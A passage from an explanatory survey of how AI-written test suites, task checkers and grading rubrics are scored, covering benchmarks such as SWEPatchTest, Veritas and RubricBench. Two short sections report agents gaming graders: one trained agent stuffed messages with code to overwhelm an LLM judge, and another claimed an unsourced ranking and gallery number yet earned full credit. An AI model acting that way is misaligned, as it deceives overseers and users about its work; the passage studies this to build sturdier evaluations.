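SWEPatchTest, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, measures both kinds of mistake on a large collection of real attempts. The researchers started with 1,144 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model graded each task's official tests out of 100, looking for weak assertions and checks tied to one particular fix, and people reviewed the results, which left 849 tasks. The researchers then removed tasks whose bugs a panel of test-writing systems could consistently reproduce, leaving 619. Because the remaining tasks are hard, scores on typical tasks would probably be higher.

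The candidates are patches, or sets of code edits, that coding agents produced while attempting these tasks. The agents ran on 23 models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. A patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. Within each task, the researchers removed patches whose text nearly matched another's and kept at most 128 correct and 128 wrong ones. The final pool has 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches, about 45 and 89 per task.

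Correct patches for the same bug can have almost nothing in common. In a task from the database Redis, a script could turn a number into scientific notation, which a later command rejected. One correct patch changed how Redis formats numbers for scripts, and another changed a condition in a number-conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but one that requires a call to a particular internal function might reject one.

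The benchmark has four main rates. For each task *i*, let

- *gᵢ* = 1 if the suite fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise;
- *wᵢ* = the number of wrong patches the suite rejects ÷ the number of wrong patches in the pool;
- *cᵢ* = the number of correct patches the suite accepts ÷ the number of correct patches in the pool.

With *N* = 619 tasks, the rates are

- reference recognition = (1/*N*) Σ *gᵢ*
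- wrong-patch detection = (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ*
- correct-patch acceptance = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ*
- joint validation = (1/*N*) × the number of tasks where *gᵢ* = *wᵢ* = *cᵢ* = 1

Reference recognition is the same measure as fail-to-pass scoring. Joint validation is much stricter, because a single mistake on any candidate patch fails the task. Suppose a model writes test suites for three tasks, and all three recognize the reference fix. The suite for task A rejects nine of ten wrong patches and accepts every correct one. The suite for task B rejects every wrong patch but accepts only half of the correct ones. The suite for task C makes no mistakes. The model scores 96.7% on wrong-patch detection and 83.3% on correct-patch acceptance, but only 33.3% on joint validation.

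Some runs end without a verdict, for instance because they time out. They count as neither acceptances nor rejections but stay in the denominator, so a suite with a 50% acceptance rate hasn't necessarily rejected the other half.

### Why the leader gets only 9% of tasks fully right

The table shows six of the configurations that Lu and colleagues tested. Most models ran in their own company's coding agent, so the differences between rows partly reflect the agents.

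| Model | Reference recognition | Wrong-patch detection | Correct-patch acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 5.17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

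GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest joint validation rate, but it got everything right on only 57 of the 619 tasks (9.2%). Its test suites rejected every wrong patch on 47.66% of tasks and accepted every correct one on 28.59%. If those two successes were unrelated, they would coincide on about 13.6% of tasks. Joint validation also requires the suite to recognize the reference fix, which may explain some of the gap. But the figures also suggest that the suites that caught every wrong patch were often so strict that they failed correct ones too.

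The tests GPT-5.6 Sol wrote often rejected correct patches along with wrong ones, most obviously on the 110 tasks from DeepSWE. There they rejected 96.82% of wrong patches but accepted only 34.26% of correct ones, and they accepted the developers' own fix on only 38.18% of tasks. They judged every patch correctly on three tasks, a joint validation rate of 2.73%. On the 167 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, they rejected fewer wrong patches (82.57%) but accepted 79.19% of correct ones, and joint validation was 16.17%.

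Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, was more balanced. It rejected 74.12% of wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones, although its joint validation was only 5.49%. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100, as Yin and colleagues do for checkers, gives scores of 53 for Claude Opus 5, 51 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order changes because the combined score, unlike joint validation, favors suites that are fairly good on many tasks over suites that are perfect on a few.

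Which profile is more useful depends on how many attempts the agent can make at each bug. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, half of them correct, and the suites perform at their average rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would keep 25 correct patches and at most 6 wrong ones, so about four in five of the kept patches would be correct. Claude Opus 4.8's would keep 38 correct patches and at most 13 wrong ones, or about three in four. Losing half of the correct patches matters a great deal if the agent gets only one attempt at each bug, but it may not matter much if the agent can easily produce more.

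To estimate uncertainty, the researchers resampled the tasks with replacement 10,000 times, keeping the number from each source benchmark fixed. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's joint validation rate was 6.95% to 11.47%. This is good evidence that the rate is low, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol is the best model. It succeeded on 32 tasks where Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and failed on 24 where Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The interval also reflects only the choice of tasks, not how much the score would change if the models wrote their suites again or faced a different pool of patches.

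A different pool of candidates could change the 9.21% joint validation rate a lot. Adding a candidate can turn a success on a task into a failure but never the reverse, so the rate can only stay the same or fall as the pool grows. If a suite classified each candidate correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would classify ten candidates without error 90% of the time. For 133 candidates, the average per task in SWEPatchTest, that falls to 26%. The real decline is probably gentler, because many patches share the same fault and a suite will tend to catch all of them or none. Even so, the 9.21% describes performance on this particular pool and is not comparable with a joint validation rate from another benchmark.

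### When the bug report doesn't say

Some of the mistakes in these rates may not be the suite's fault. Lu and colleagues examine a task from Caddy, a web server whose `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses it should use. The bug report said that Caddy failed to start if the setting contained more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses and let individual sites override them.

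GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix, but its results on some other patches differed from the official labels. The test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. Across all patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

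The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting. Demanding an error therefore looks like a real fault in the test, because it adds an unstated requirement. The test is less clearly at fault in the disagreement about order. If the order makes no difference to users, the official tests are too strict and the patch's label is wrong. If it does matter, an expert on Caddy might know that, but a writer with only the report would have to work it out from the code. The score counts both disagreements as errors by GPT-5.6 Sol.

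### Choosing the wrong programs

Averages such as wrong-patch detection also depend on how often each fault appears in the pool. Programmers make some mistakes far more often than others, so a suite that catches only the common ones can score close to 100%. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a small set of wrong programs that fail in different ways. They run every wrong program on the official tests and put the results in a matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test. A 1 means the program fails the test, and a 0 means it passes.

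Here is such a matrix for the delivery program, with tests on orders of 10, 49, 50 and 60.

| Wrong program | 10 | 49 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges everybody 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never charges | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule reversed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free only above 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free from 51 up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free from 45 up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Free only above 50" and "free from 51 up" have identical rows. The row for "rule reversed" is the sum of the rows for "charges everybody 5" and "never charges". That leaves four independent rows, meaning none can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. The number of independent rows is the rank of the matrix, and the scorer keeps that many programs.

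Several sets of four programs would work, so Luo and colleagues look for the one with the least overlap. For each pair of programs, they divide the number of tests that both fail by the number that at least one fails, and average over all pairs. "Charges everybody 5", "never charges", "free only above 50" and "free from 45 up" have an average overlap of 1/6. Replacing "never charges" with "rule reversed" raises it to 1/4. Finding the best set is too slow for large matrices, so their algorithm starts with a random set, makes any swap that reduces the overlap, and repeats this from many other random sets.

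Reducing overlap in which tests the selected programs fail matters because a set chosen only for independence can omit a program that would expose a weak suite. In an example from the paper, program P fails only test 3, program Q fails tests 2 and 3, and program R fails only test 2. The rank is two, and any two of the programs are independent. If the scorer keeps P and Q, a suite containing only test 3 gets a perfect score, even though R would pass it. P and R have no failed tests in common, so the algorithm favors this pair, and a suite then needs both tests 2 and 3 to get a perfect score.

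The rank is also an upper limit on how many tests are necessary. If it is four, some set of four tests from the matrix will catch every wrong program in it. The results of the other tests are combinations of those four, so a program that passed the four would pass every test and would not have been labelled wrong. Fewer can be enough, as in the delivery example, where the tests at 49 and 50 catch all six programs.

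Duplicates can inflate a score. The weak suite, which tests only orders of 10 and 60, catches three of the six programs in the table and two of the four that the algorithm keeps. If 96 more people submitted the program that never charges, the suite would catch 99 of 102 programs, or 97%, without checking anything new. Its score on the selected set would still be 50%.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to more than two million submissions to programming contests. They removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, since almost any suite would catch those. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, about 11 per problem. On a sample of 100 problems, tests written with Claude 4 using one method caught almost every wrong program in the full pool but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Drawing 20 wrong programs at random per problem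 didn't help, because the common faults still dominated. On the whole benchmark, the best of the models and methods they tried, all now fairly old, caught 62.96% of the wrong programs.

That figure doesn't measure false rejection. TC-Bench has eight correct programs for each problem and discards any generated test that one of them fails. It then measures how many wrong programs the remaining tests catch, and reports the share of tests it kept as a separate score.

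The matrix method is also hard to apply to repairs in large projects. The rank can't be higher than the number of tests, and Mündler and colleagues found that developers add only about three tests with a typical fix, too few to distinguish many kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues instead choose patches with different text, which works with any number of tests. But patches with different text can share a fault, so their pool may include some common mistakes many times.

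Another option is to write the wrong patches deliberately. In *SWE-Mutation*, a 2026 benchmark that Lu and colleagues compare with their own, agents plant faults in 800 tasks across ten programming languages. The benchmark has 2,636 wrong patches, about three per task, and also uses fail-to-pass scoring. Planting faults avoids waiting for agents to make interesting mistakes, but the benchmark has no alternative correct patches, so, like a mutation score, it is little help in measuring how often tests reject correct patches.

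### How far to trust the labels

All these scores use the official verdict on each candidate as ground truth. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked those verdicts on SWE-bench Verified. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests, all submitted by the 30 highest-ranked agents. They then wrote stronger tests for the benchmark's 500 tasks, which rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

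They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages. In the first, it wrote extra tests from the bug report, the reference fix and the existing tests, loosened any that depended on details of the reference fix, and added tests for related code that no test ran. In the second, it wrote new patches that looked plausible and passed the official tests, and three models voted on whether each patch behaved the same way as the reference fix. GPT-5 then wrote a test to catch each patch that behaved differently but passed the new tests, and loosened any test that an equivalent patch failed.

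The initial tests exposed at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. Covering more code raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251, just over half of the benchmark.

One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Developers wanted to change how it passes a database password to another program. The reference fix first converts the password to text, because the function that starts the other program accepts only text. The official test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords, so it is somewhat debatable whether those patches are wrong, much as with the order of addresses in Caddy.

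The researchers inspected the stronger tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks wrongly required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests by hand. Leaving out the stronger tests for those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the main result doesn't depend on the corrections. They also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the number of bad labels found seems to depend heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked.

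If some patches labelled correct are really wrong, a good suite loses marks for rejecting them. If a fifth of the patches SWEPatchTest labels correct were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected all of those, the 50.20% they accepted would come from the remaining 80%. The suites would then have accepted about 63% of the patches that are really correct. Even on these generous assumptions, bad labels would explain only part of the low acceptance rate.

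Mislabelled patches could have a larger effect on joint validation, because a single one is enough to make a perfect suite fail the task. If half of the tasks had such a patch, as in SWE-bench Verified, suites that judged every patch correctly could score at most 50%. The ceiling for SWEPatchTest is unknown. Its screening removed many tasks with poor official tests, including 270 of the 731 from SWE-Bench Pro, which should make wrong labels rarer. But it keeps up to 128 patches labelled correct for each task, which creates more chances for at least one wrong label.

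A low score can come from wrong labels as well as from errors in the suite, so it helps to read a sample of the disagreements between the two alongside the bug reports. Where the bug report and the project's documentation leave the correct behaviour open, the fairest choice is to drop the candidate from the score, because the suite's writer could not have known which behaviour the official tests require.

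## Scoring checkers written for agent tasks

A test suite can run a function on any input and compare the result with the expected one. When an agent books a flight, edits a spreadsheet or sets up a server, the checker can usually examine only what the agent left behind, such as a changed database, some files or a record of the conversation. Before any agent has tried the task, the checker's writer has to decide what in that evidence would count as success.

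Some mistakes leave no trace in the final state. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks and checkers for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. The paper notes that a check on the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends with the same file. A log of the agent's actions helps. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated phone, checks every action that changes something, so it can distinguish an agent that put an event in the right place the first time from one that put it in the wrong place and then corrected it.

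### What the writer gets to see

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness for writing checkers under these conditions. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds back the results of its actions. The researchers compared Veritas with seven general-purpose harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. In the main comparison, every harness ran the same model, GLM-5.2.

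They used four benchmarks with official checkers. In τ²-bench, an agent deals with customers of an airline or a bank. SWE-bench Verified asks for code repairs. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and TB-Science 0.1 does the same for scientific work. (Veritas was also at or near the top on two simpler benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, but there the writer sees both answers first.)

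For each task, the writer gets the task statement, the starting environment and a short description of what the checker will receive. It doesn't get a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt at the task. On τ²-bench, the checker receives the conversation and the database before and after, while on the two terminal benchmarks it receives only the final state of the files. The τ²-bench task statement also includes the author's note on what the task tests, a hint that a real customer's request would lack.

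Once the model finishes, an automatic probe tests the checker. If the checker crashes or passes something certainly wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one more try. Every harness included this retry.

### Certifying the official verdicts

To score the checkers, Zhang and colleagues needed candidates with trustworthy labels. On τ²-bench, each task had up to three candidates: an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. On SWE-bench Verified, they used the reference fix, no fix, and the reference fix with one added line missing. On the terminal benchmarks, they ran the reference solution, ran nothing, or ran a shortened version of the solution. They also damaged the reference solution's output, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record.

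The official checker then labels each candidate. Since official checkers make mistakes too, the researchers set five conditions, or gates, for using these verdicts as labels:

1. The official checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. If someone deletes one of its checks, the verdict on at least one candidate exposes the deletion.
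4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the candidate or the checker is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third gate reverses mutation testing by planting the fault in the checker and requiring the candidates to reveal it. Only the first, second and fourth gates applied to the terminal benchmarks, so their labels are less reliable.

Of 146 τ²-bench tasks, 89 qualified. On 33 of the others, the official checker accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On the remaining 24, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. Leaving these tasks out makes the labels more reliable, but the scores then don't cover requests where the agent should change nothing.

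The researchers excluded half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because the reference solution or the environment didn't work in their set-up. On the other 33, the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 cut or damaged versions of the reference solution. Of these 44, 34 still met every requirement of the task, including 15 where the cut didn't change the result, for example because it removed only a printed message. The other 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check, and the researchers removed them.

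A wider audit found other lenient official checkers. One, in a benchmark of professional work called Agents' Last Exam, gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". On 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, the official tests gave full marks to the reference fix even with one block of its changes missing. Some SWEPatchTest tasks come from DeepSWE, so some patches labelled correct in SWEPatchTest may be incomplete.

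### Cohen's kappa

If six of ten candidates are wrong, a checker that rejects everything agrees with the official verdicts 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement of this sort. Let *a* be the share of candidates on which the two verdicts agree, *v* the share that the checker passes, and *l* the share that the official checker passes. The agreement expected by chance is

*e* = *vl* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *l*)

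and kappa is

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Suppose four of ten candidates are correct, and a checker passes two of the correct ones and rejects the other eight candidates. Then *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so κ = 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55. For the checker that rejects everything, *a* and *e* are both 0.6, so κ is 0.

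Zhang and colleagues mainly report a stricter version, strict kappa, which counts a missing verdict as an error by replacing it with the opposite of the official verdict. If the same checker crashes on two of the wrong candidates, strict kappa counts both as passes. Then *a* falls to 0.6, *e* becomes 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. Ordinary kappa is 0.5 on the eight candidates the checker did judge.

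This is a harsh penalty. Someone using the checker might treat a crash as a fail, which would have been right both times. A checker that rejects everything scores 0, which can also beat the score of one that is usually right but often crashes. It therefore helps to see both the number of missing verdicts and the kappa for the remaining cases.

### The harness matters a great deal

The table gives strict kappa with GLM-5.2 in every harness. OpenCode has its own column because Veritas is OpenCode with three additions.

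| Benchmark (tasks) | Weakest general harness | OpenCode | Strongest general harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58) | 0.164 | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138) | 0.396 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (33) | −0.043 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (39) | −0.201 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Scores vary widely between general harnesses, from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench with the same model. Veritas's lead over the best of them is much less certain, because each figure comes from one run. Two runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, more than the gap between Claude Code and Veritas there. Veritas's gain of 0.224 over plain OpenCode is better evidence that its additions help.

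But the researchers developed those additions partly on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table. In each of 32 rounds, they or a model proposed a change and tested whether it improved agreement with the official verdicts. They kept four changes, two of which affect these results. They added the terminal benchmarks only after settling the design, so those rows are a fairer test. Veritas still beat OpenCode on both, by 0.13 and 0.07, though on few tasks.

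With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model maker's own harness on all four benchmarks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it lost to Codex CLI on all three that the researchers could score. GPT-5.6 Sol led on SWEPatchTest, but in Veritas it scored 0.277 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.680 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Skill at writing test suites for code may therefore be a poor guide to skill at writing checkers.

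### Missing checkers and rejected solutions

On Terminal-Bench, the general harnesses lost points mainly because they often failed to produce a working checker. The harness pi had the highest kappa on the candidates it judged (0.671), but 67 of the 189 candidates got no verdict, and its strict kappa was 0.048. Veritas left only seven candidates without a verdict. Strong models can have this problem too. In Veritas, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered checkers for all 11 airline tasks in τ²-bench but for none of the 47 banking tasks.

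Checkers that ran mostly erred by rejecting correct work, as Yin and colleagues also found. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the wrong candidates made by cutting or damaging the reference solution. But they accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions. At most seven of the other 18 had no verdict, so the checkers rejected at least 11 correct solutions. Plain OpenCode's checkers accepted 12 reference solutions, three fewer than Veritas's.

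Veritas's three additions are a list of the available evidence, a library of rules, and a set of writing principles.

The evidence list limits the writer to checking what the checker will be able to see, and ranks a database record above anything in the conversation. In one banking task, the agent had to log that it had verified a customer's identity. The researchers removed the logging step from a successful run. Plain OpenCode's checker still passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation, while Veritas's checker looked for the database record and rejected the run. On SWE-bench, the list mainly reduced the number of candidates with no verdict, which was 15 with the list and 46 without it.

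The rule library supplies requirements that the task leaves out. For example, an airline customer with silver membership wanted to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. Without Veritas's additions, Claude Code saw that no existing basic-economy booking included a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a checker that rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the additions, it found a rule that silver members get two free bags in economy and guessed, correctly, that basic economy allows one fewer.

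Removing the library lowered Veritas's score on τ²-bench from 0.787 to 0.472, but the library's help is partly specific to that benchmark. Its 77 airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, and its 698 banking entries are the titles of τ²-bench policy documents. A company with its own policies would have to build its own library.

The nine writing principles made the largest difference on τ²-bench. Without them the score fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode, because the writer used the extra information to add more checks, which rejected more correct work. The principles require the writer to judge results rather than methods, accept equivalent answers, and always deliver a file that loads.

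They also warn against accepting work that merely looks finished. In one TB-Science task, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The environment contains a placeholder that always answers with the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's checker accepted the placeholder because it tested only whether the answer was a point on the plate. Veritas's checker simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm of each, so it rejected the placeholder.

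### Candidates that are too easy to reject

The damaged candidates are often much cruder than an agent's real mistakes. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent gets 11 protein sequences with certain positions marked and has to predict the marked positions in six more. Only one answer is correct, and the model writing the checker doesn't have it. In their makers' own harnesses, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote a checker that accepted only the model's own answer. Both answers were wrong, so the checkers rejected the reference solution. In Veritas, both models wrote checkers that tested only the format and whether each predicted position held a cysteine, the amino acid at every marked position in the examples.

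Veritas's checkers agreed with the official verdict on all seven candidates, but every wrong candidate had a missing or visibly damaged answer file. An agent that picked the wrong cysteines would have passed the checkers. Veritas's good score on this task depends on there being no ordinary wrong answer among the candidates. Adding agents' real failed attempts would make the test much more informative.

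A similar gap can let weak checkers into training data. In Wang and colleagues' system, one agent creates a starting state and a finished state for each task. A second agent writes the checker without seeing the first agent's scripts, because a checker written by the first agent tends to retrace the steps that agent took to build the finished state. The checker has to score the starting state 0 and the finished state 1.

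A checker that only looks for a file can meet both conditions. If the task is to export a spreadsheet as a PDF, the file is absent at the start and present at the end, so the checker scores both states correctly. But it would also give a score of 1 to an empty file with the right name. Wang and colleagues therefore scan for code that awards credit for a file's existence without examining its contents, and send the checker back if they find any. They don't measure how often checkers have this flaw. They also have a strong model attempt each task and another model judge the final screenshot. If the judge and the checker keep disagreeing, they send the checker back for revision.

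### When a language model is part of the checker

Some results are hard to check with ordinary code. GAIA2's human-designed checker compares an agent's actions with a list of required ones. It checks for exact matches on details such as which email the agent answered, and uses an LLM to judge the wording of messages.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version to train an agent, the agent began filling its messages with increasingly complex code. The messages contained no meaningful answer, but they overwhelmed the judge into passing them. Adding a general check on message style stopped this.

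Giving the judge a narrow job also helps. On 450 runs that people had labelled, GAIA2's checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. When the same model judged each whole run at once, with all the actions and criteria in front of it, agreement fell to 72%, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct. It often passed incorrect runs, whereas Veritas's checkers were too strict, so the likely direction of error depends on how a checker works.

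### Passes that agents didn't earn

An agent can also satisfy a checker without doing the intended work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call this an unearned pass. They define the integrity gap as the share of passes that are unearned. They had language models read the full records of 3,810 passing runs on five published benchmarks. The benchmarks' official checkers are not AI-written, but an AI-written checker that sees only the final result would also miss unearned passes.

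The researchers count an unearned pass as deliberate exploitation only if there is evidence of what the agent did, that it did so intentionally, and that this affected the grade. In one run without such evidence, an agent retrieved only the opening of an article about famous artworks, but claimed that the article ranked a particular work 17th, added a gallery number it had no source for, and got full credit.

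The rate of these other unearned passes varied widely between models and benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, they affected 29 of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex passed and four of the 96 that GPT-6 Astra passed. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, the rate was below 4% for all six models.

It is hard to say how reliable these judgments are. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as earned or unearned and agreed on 34 (87%), but kappa was only 0.25 because one label was so common that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. When they also separated deliberate exploitation from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs. The language models gave the same labels on all 31, though those were probably the clearer cases.

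## Comparing AI-written rubrics with experts' rubrics

For work such as medical advice or a business plan, researchers usually score a model's rubric by comparing it with an expert's rubric for the same request. They can match the items on the two lists, or grade the same answers with both rubrics and compare the grades. These methods can give different results, because two rubrics with few items in common may still produce similar grades.

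### Matching items

*RubricBench* gives the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes without mentioning either. Suppose an expert's rubric for this request has five items and a model's has 13. Two of the model's items match the expert's item on rest breaks, one matches the item on accessible routes, and the other ten match nothing. Three measures describe the result:

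- *Recall* is the share of the expert's items that at least one generated item matches. Here it is 2/5, or 40%.
- The *unmatched rate* is the share of generated items that match none of the expert's. Here it is 10/13, or 77%.
- *F1* combines recall with precision, which is the share of generated items that do match (3/13, or 23%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.29.

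F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good score by writing hundreds of items to cover the expert's five.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a match. *RubricBench* matches two items only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers, so "is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "does it mention concept X?". *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers financial research, requires the same demand and the same expected value, so two items asking for a company's revenue don't match if they give different figures. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), Skalnes, Price and colleagues found that F1 varied from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 depending on the definition of a match they gave the matching model. F1 scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

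### Comparing verdicts

*Preference accuracy* is the share of answer pairs on which a judge using the rubric picks the answer that people preferred. Guessing would score about 50%. This measure doesn't assume that the expert's rubric is right, so it can score the expert's rubric too.

*Rank correlation* uses several answers to the same request. *GenRubric* (2026), for example, scores eight answers with each rubric and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

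ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of answers and *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Suppose the expert's rubric ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the model's ranks them B, A, C, D. Two answers each move by one place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Some papers use Kendall's tau (τ), which compares how the two rubrics order each pair of answers. In the same example, the rubrics order five of the six pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

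Neither correlation reflects how high the scores are. If a model's rubric scored every answer 30 points lower than the expert's, both correlations would still be 1, but many more answers would fall below a pass mark. *FinAutoRubric* therefore also reports the average absolute difference between the two scores.

### The gap on RubricBench

*RubricBench*, from March 2026, has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences, covering chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. The researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the request had several stated or implied requirements, the worse answer had features that could make it look better, such as neater formatting or being at least one and a half times as long, or the reasoning contained errors that the final answer might hide.

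Two annotators independently wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each request, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping what the annotators agreed on and dropping anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The team then checked for contradictions and overlaps, and tried some of the rubrics on other answers. Most final rubrics had four to six items.

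Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the experts' rubric. Everything else stayed the same.

| Judging model | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Expert rubric | Gain from expert over self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
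| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

The gain from experts' rubrics ranged from 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 19 points higher with self-written rubrics than with no rubric, but each of the other models gained less than 7 points.

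People also judged less accurately with the generated rubrics. Two people judged a random sample of 100 pairs and chose the right answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same sample, Gemini chose the right answer 83% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 54% with its own.

Sampling more rubrics from the same model didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most a point. But with only two items drawn at random from the experts' rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

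The researchers also compared items from five methods of generating rubrics with the experts' items. The generated rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' items, and between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched none of the experts'. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from broad criteria that people wrote. The model that did the matching agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200 items, and chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

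Item matching also predicted accuracy poorly. Of the methods compared, RocketEval had the highest F1 (38.3%) and Auto-Rubric had one of the lowest (28.3%). But with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, they were almost equally accurate (56.6% and 56.8%).

### An impossible request

One user in *RubricBench* asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". The experts considered handling every case unrealistic. Their rubric required the answer to say so, state which queries it would cover, and provide code for those. The generated rubric required the answer to handle all the cases and to use particular programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned.

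One answer offered a partial converter but claimed it handled everything. The other explained that full conversion wasn't feasible and proposed a solution for a limited set of queries. The experts' rubric favoured the honest answer, and the generated rubric favoured the misleading one.

In a case like this, item matching would show only that the generated rubric had missed some items. Comparing the verdicts also shows that the missing items were the ones that separated the two answers.

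The safety pairs had the largest gap. With one rubric-writing method, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer on 25.3% of them using its own rubrics and 91.3% using the experts'. In one example, the right answer was a refusal, but the generated rubric gave credit for supplying the explicit details the user had asked for.

### Other explanations for the gap

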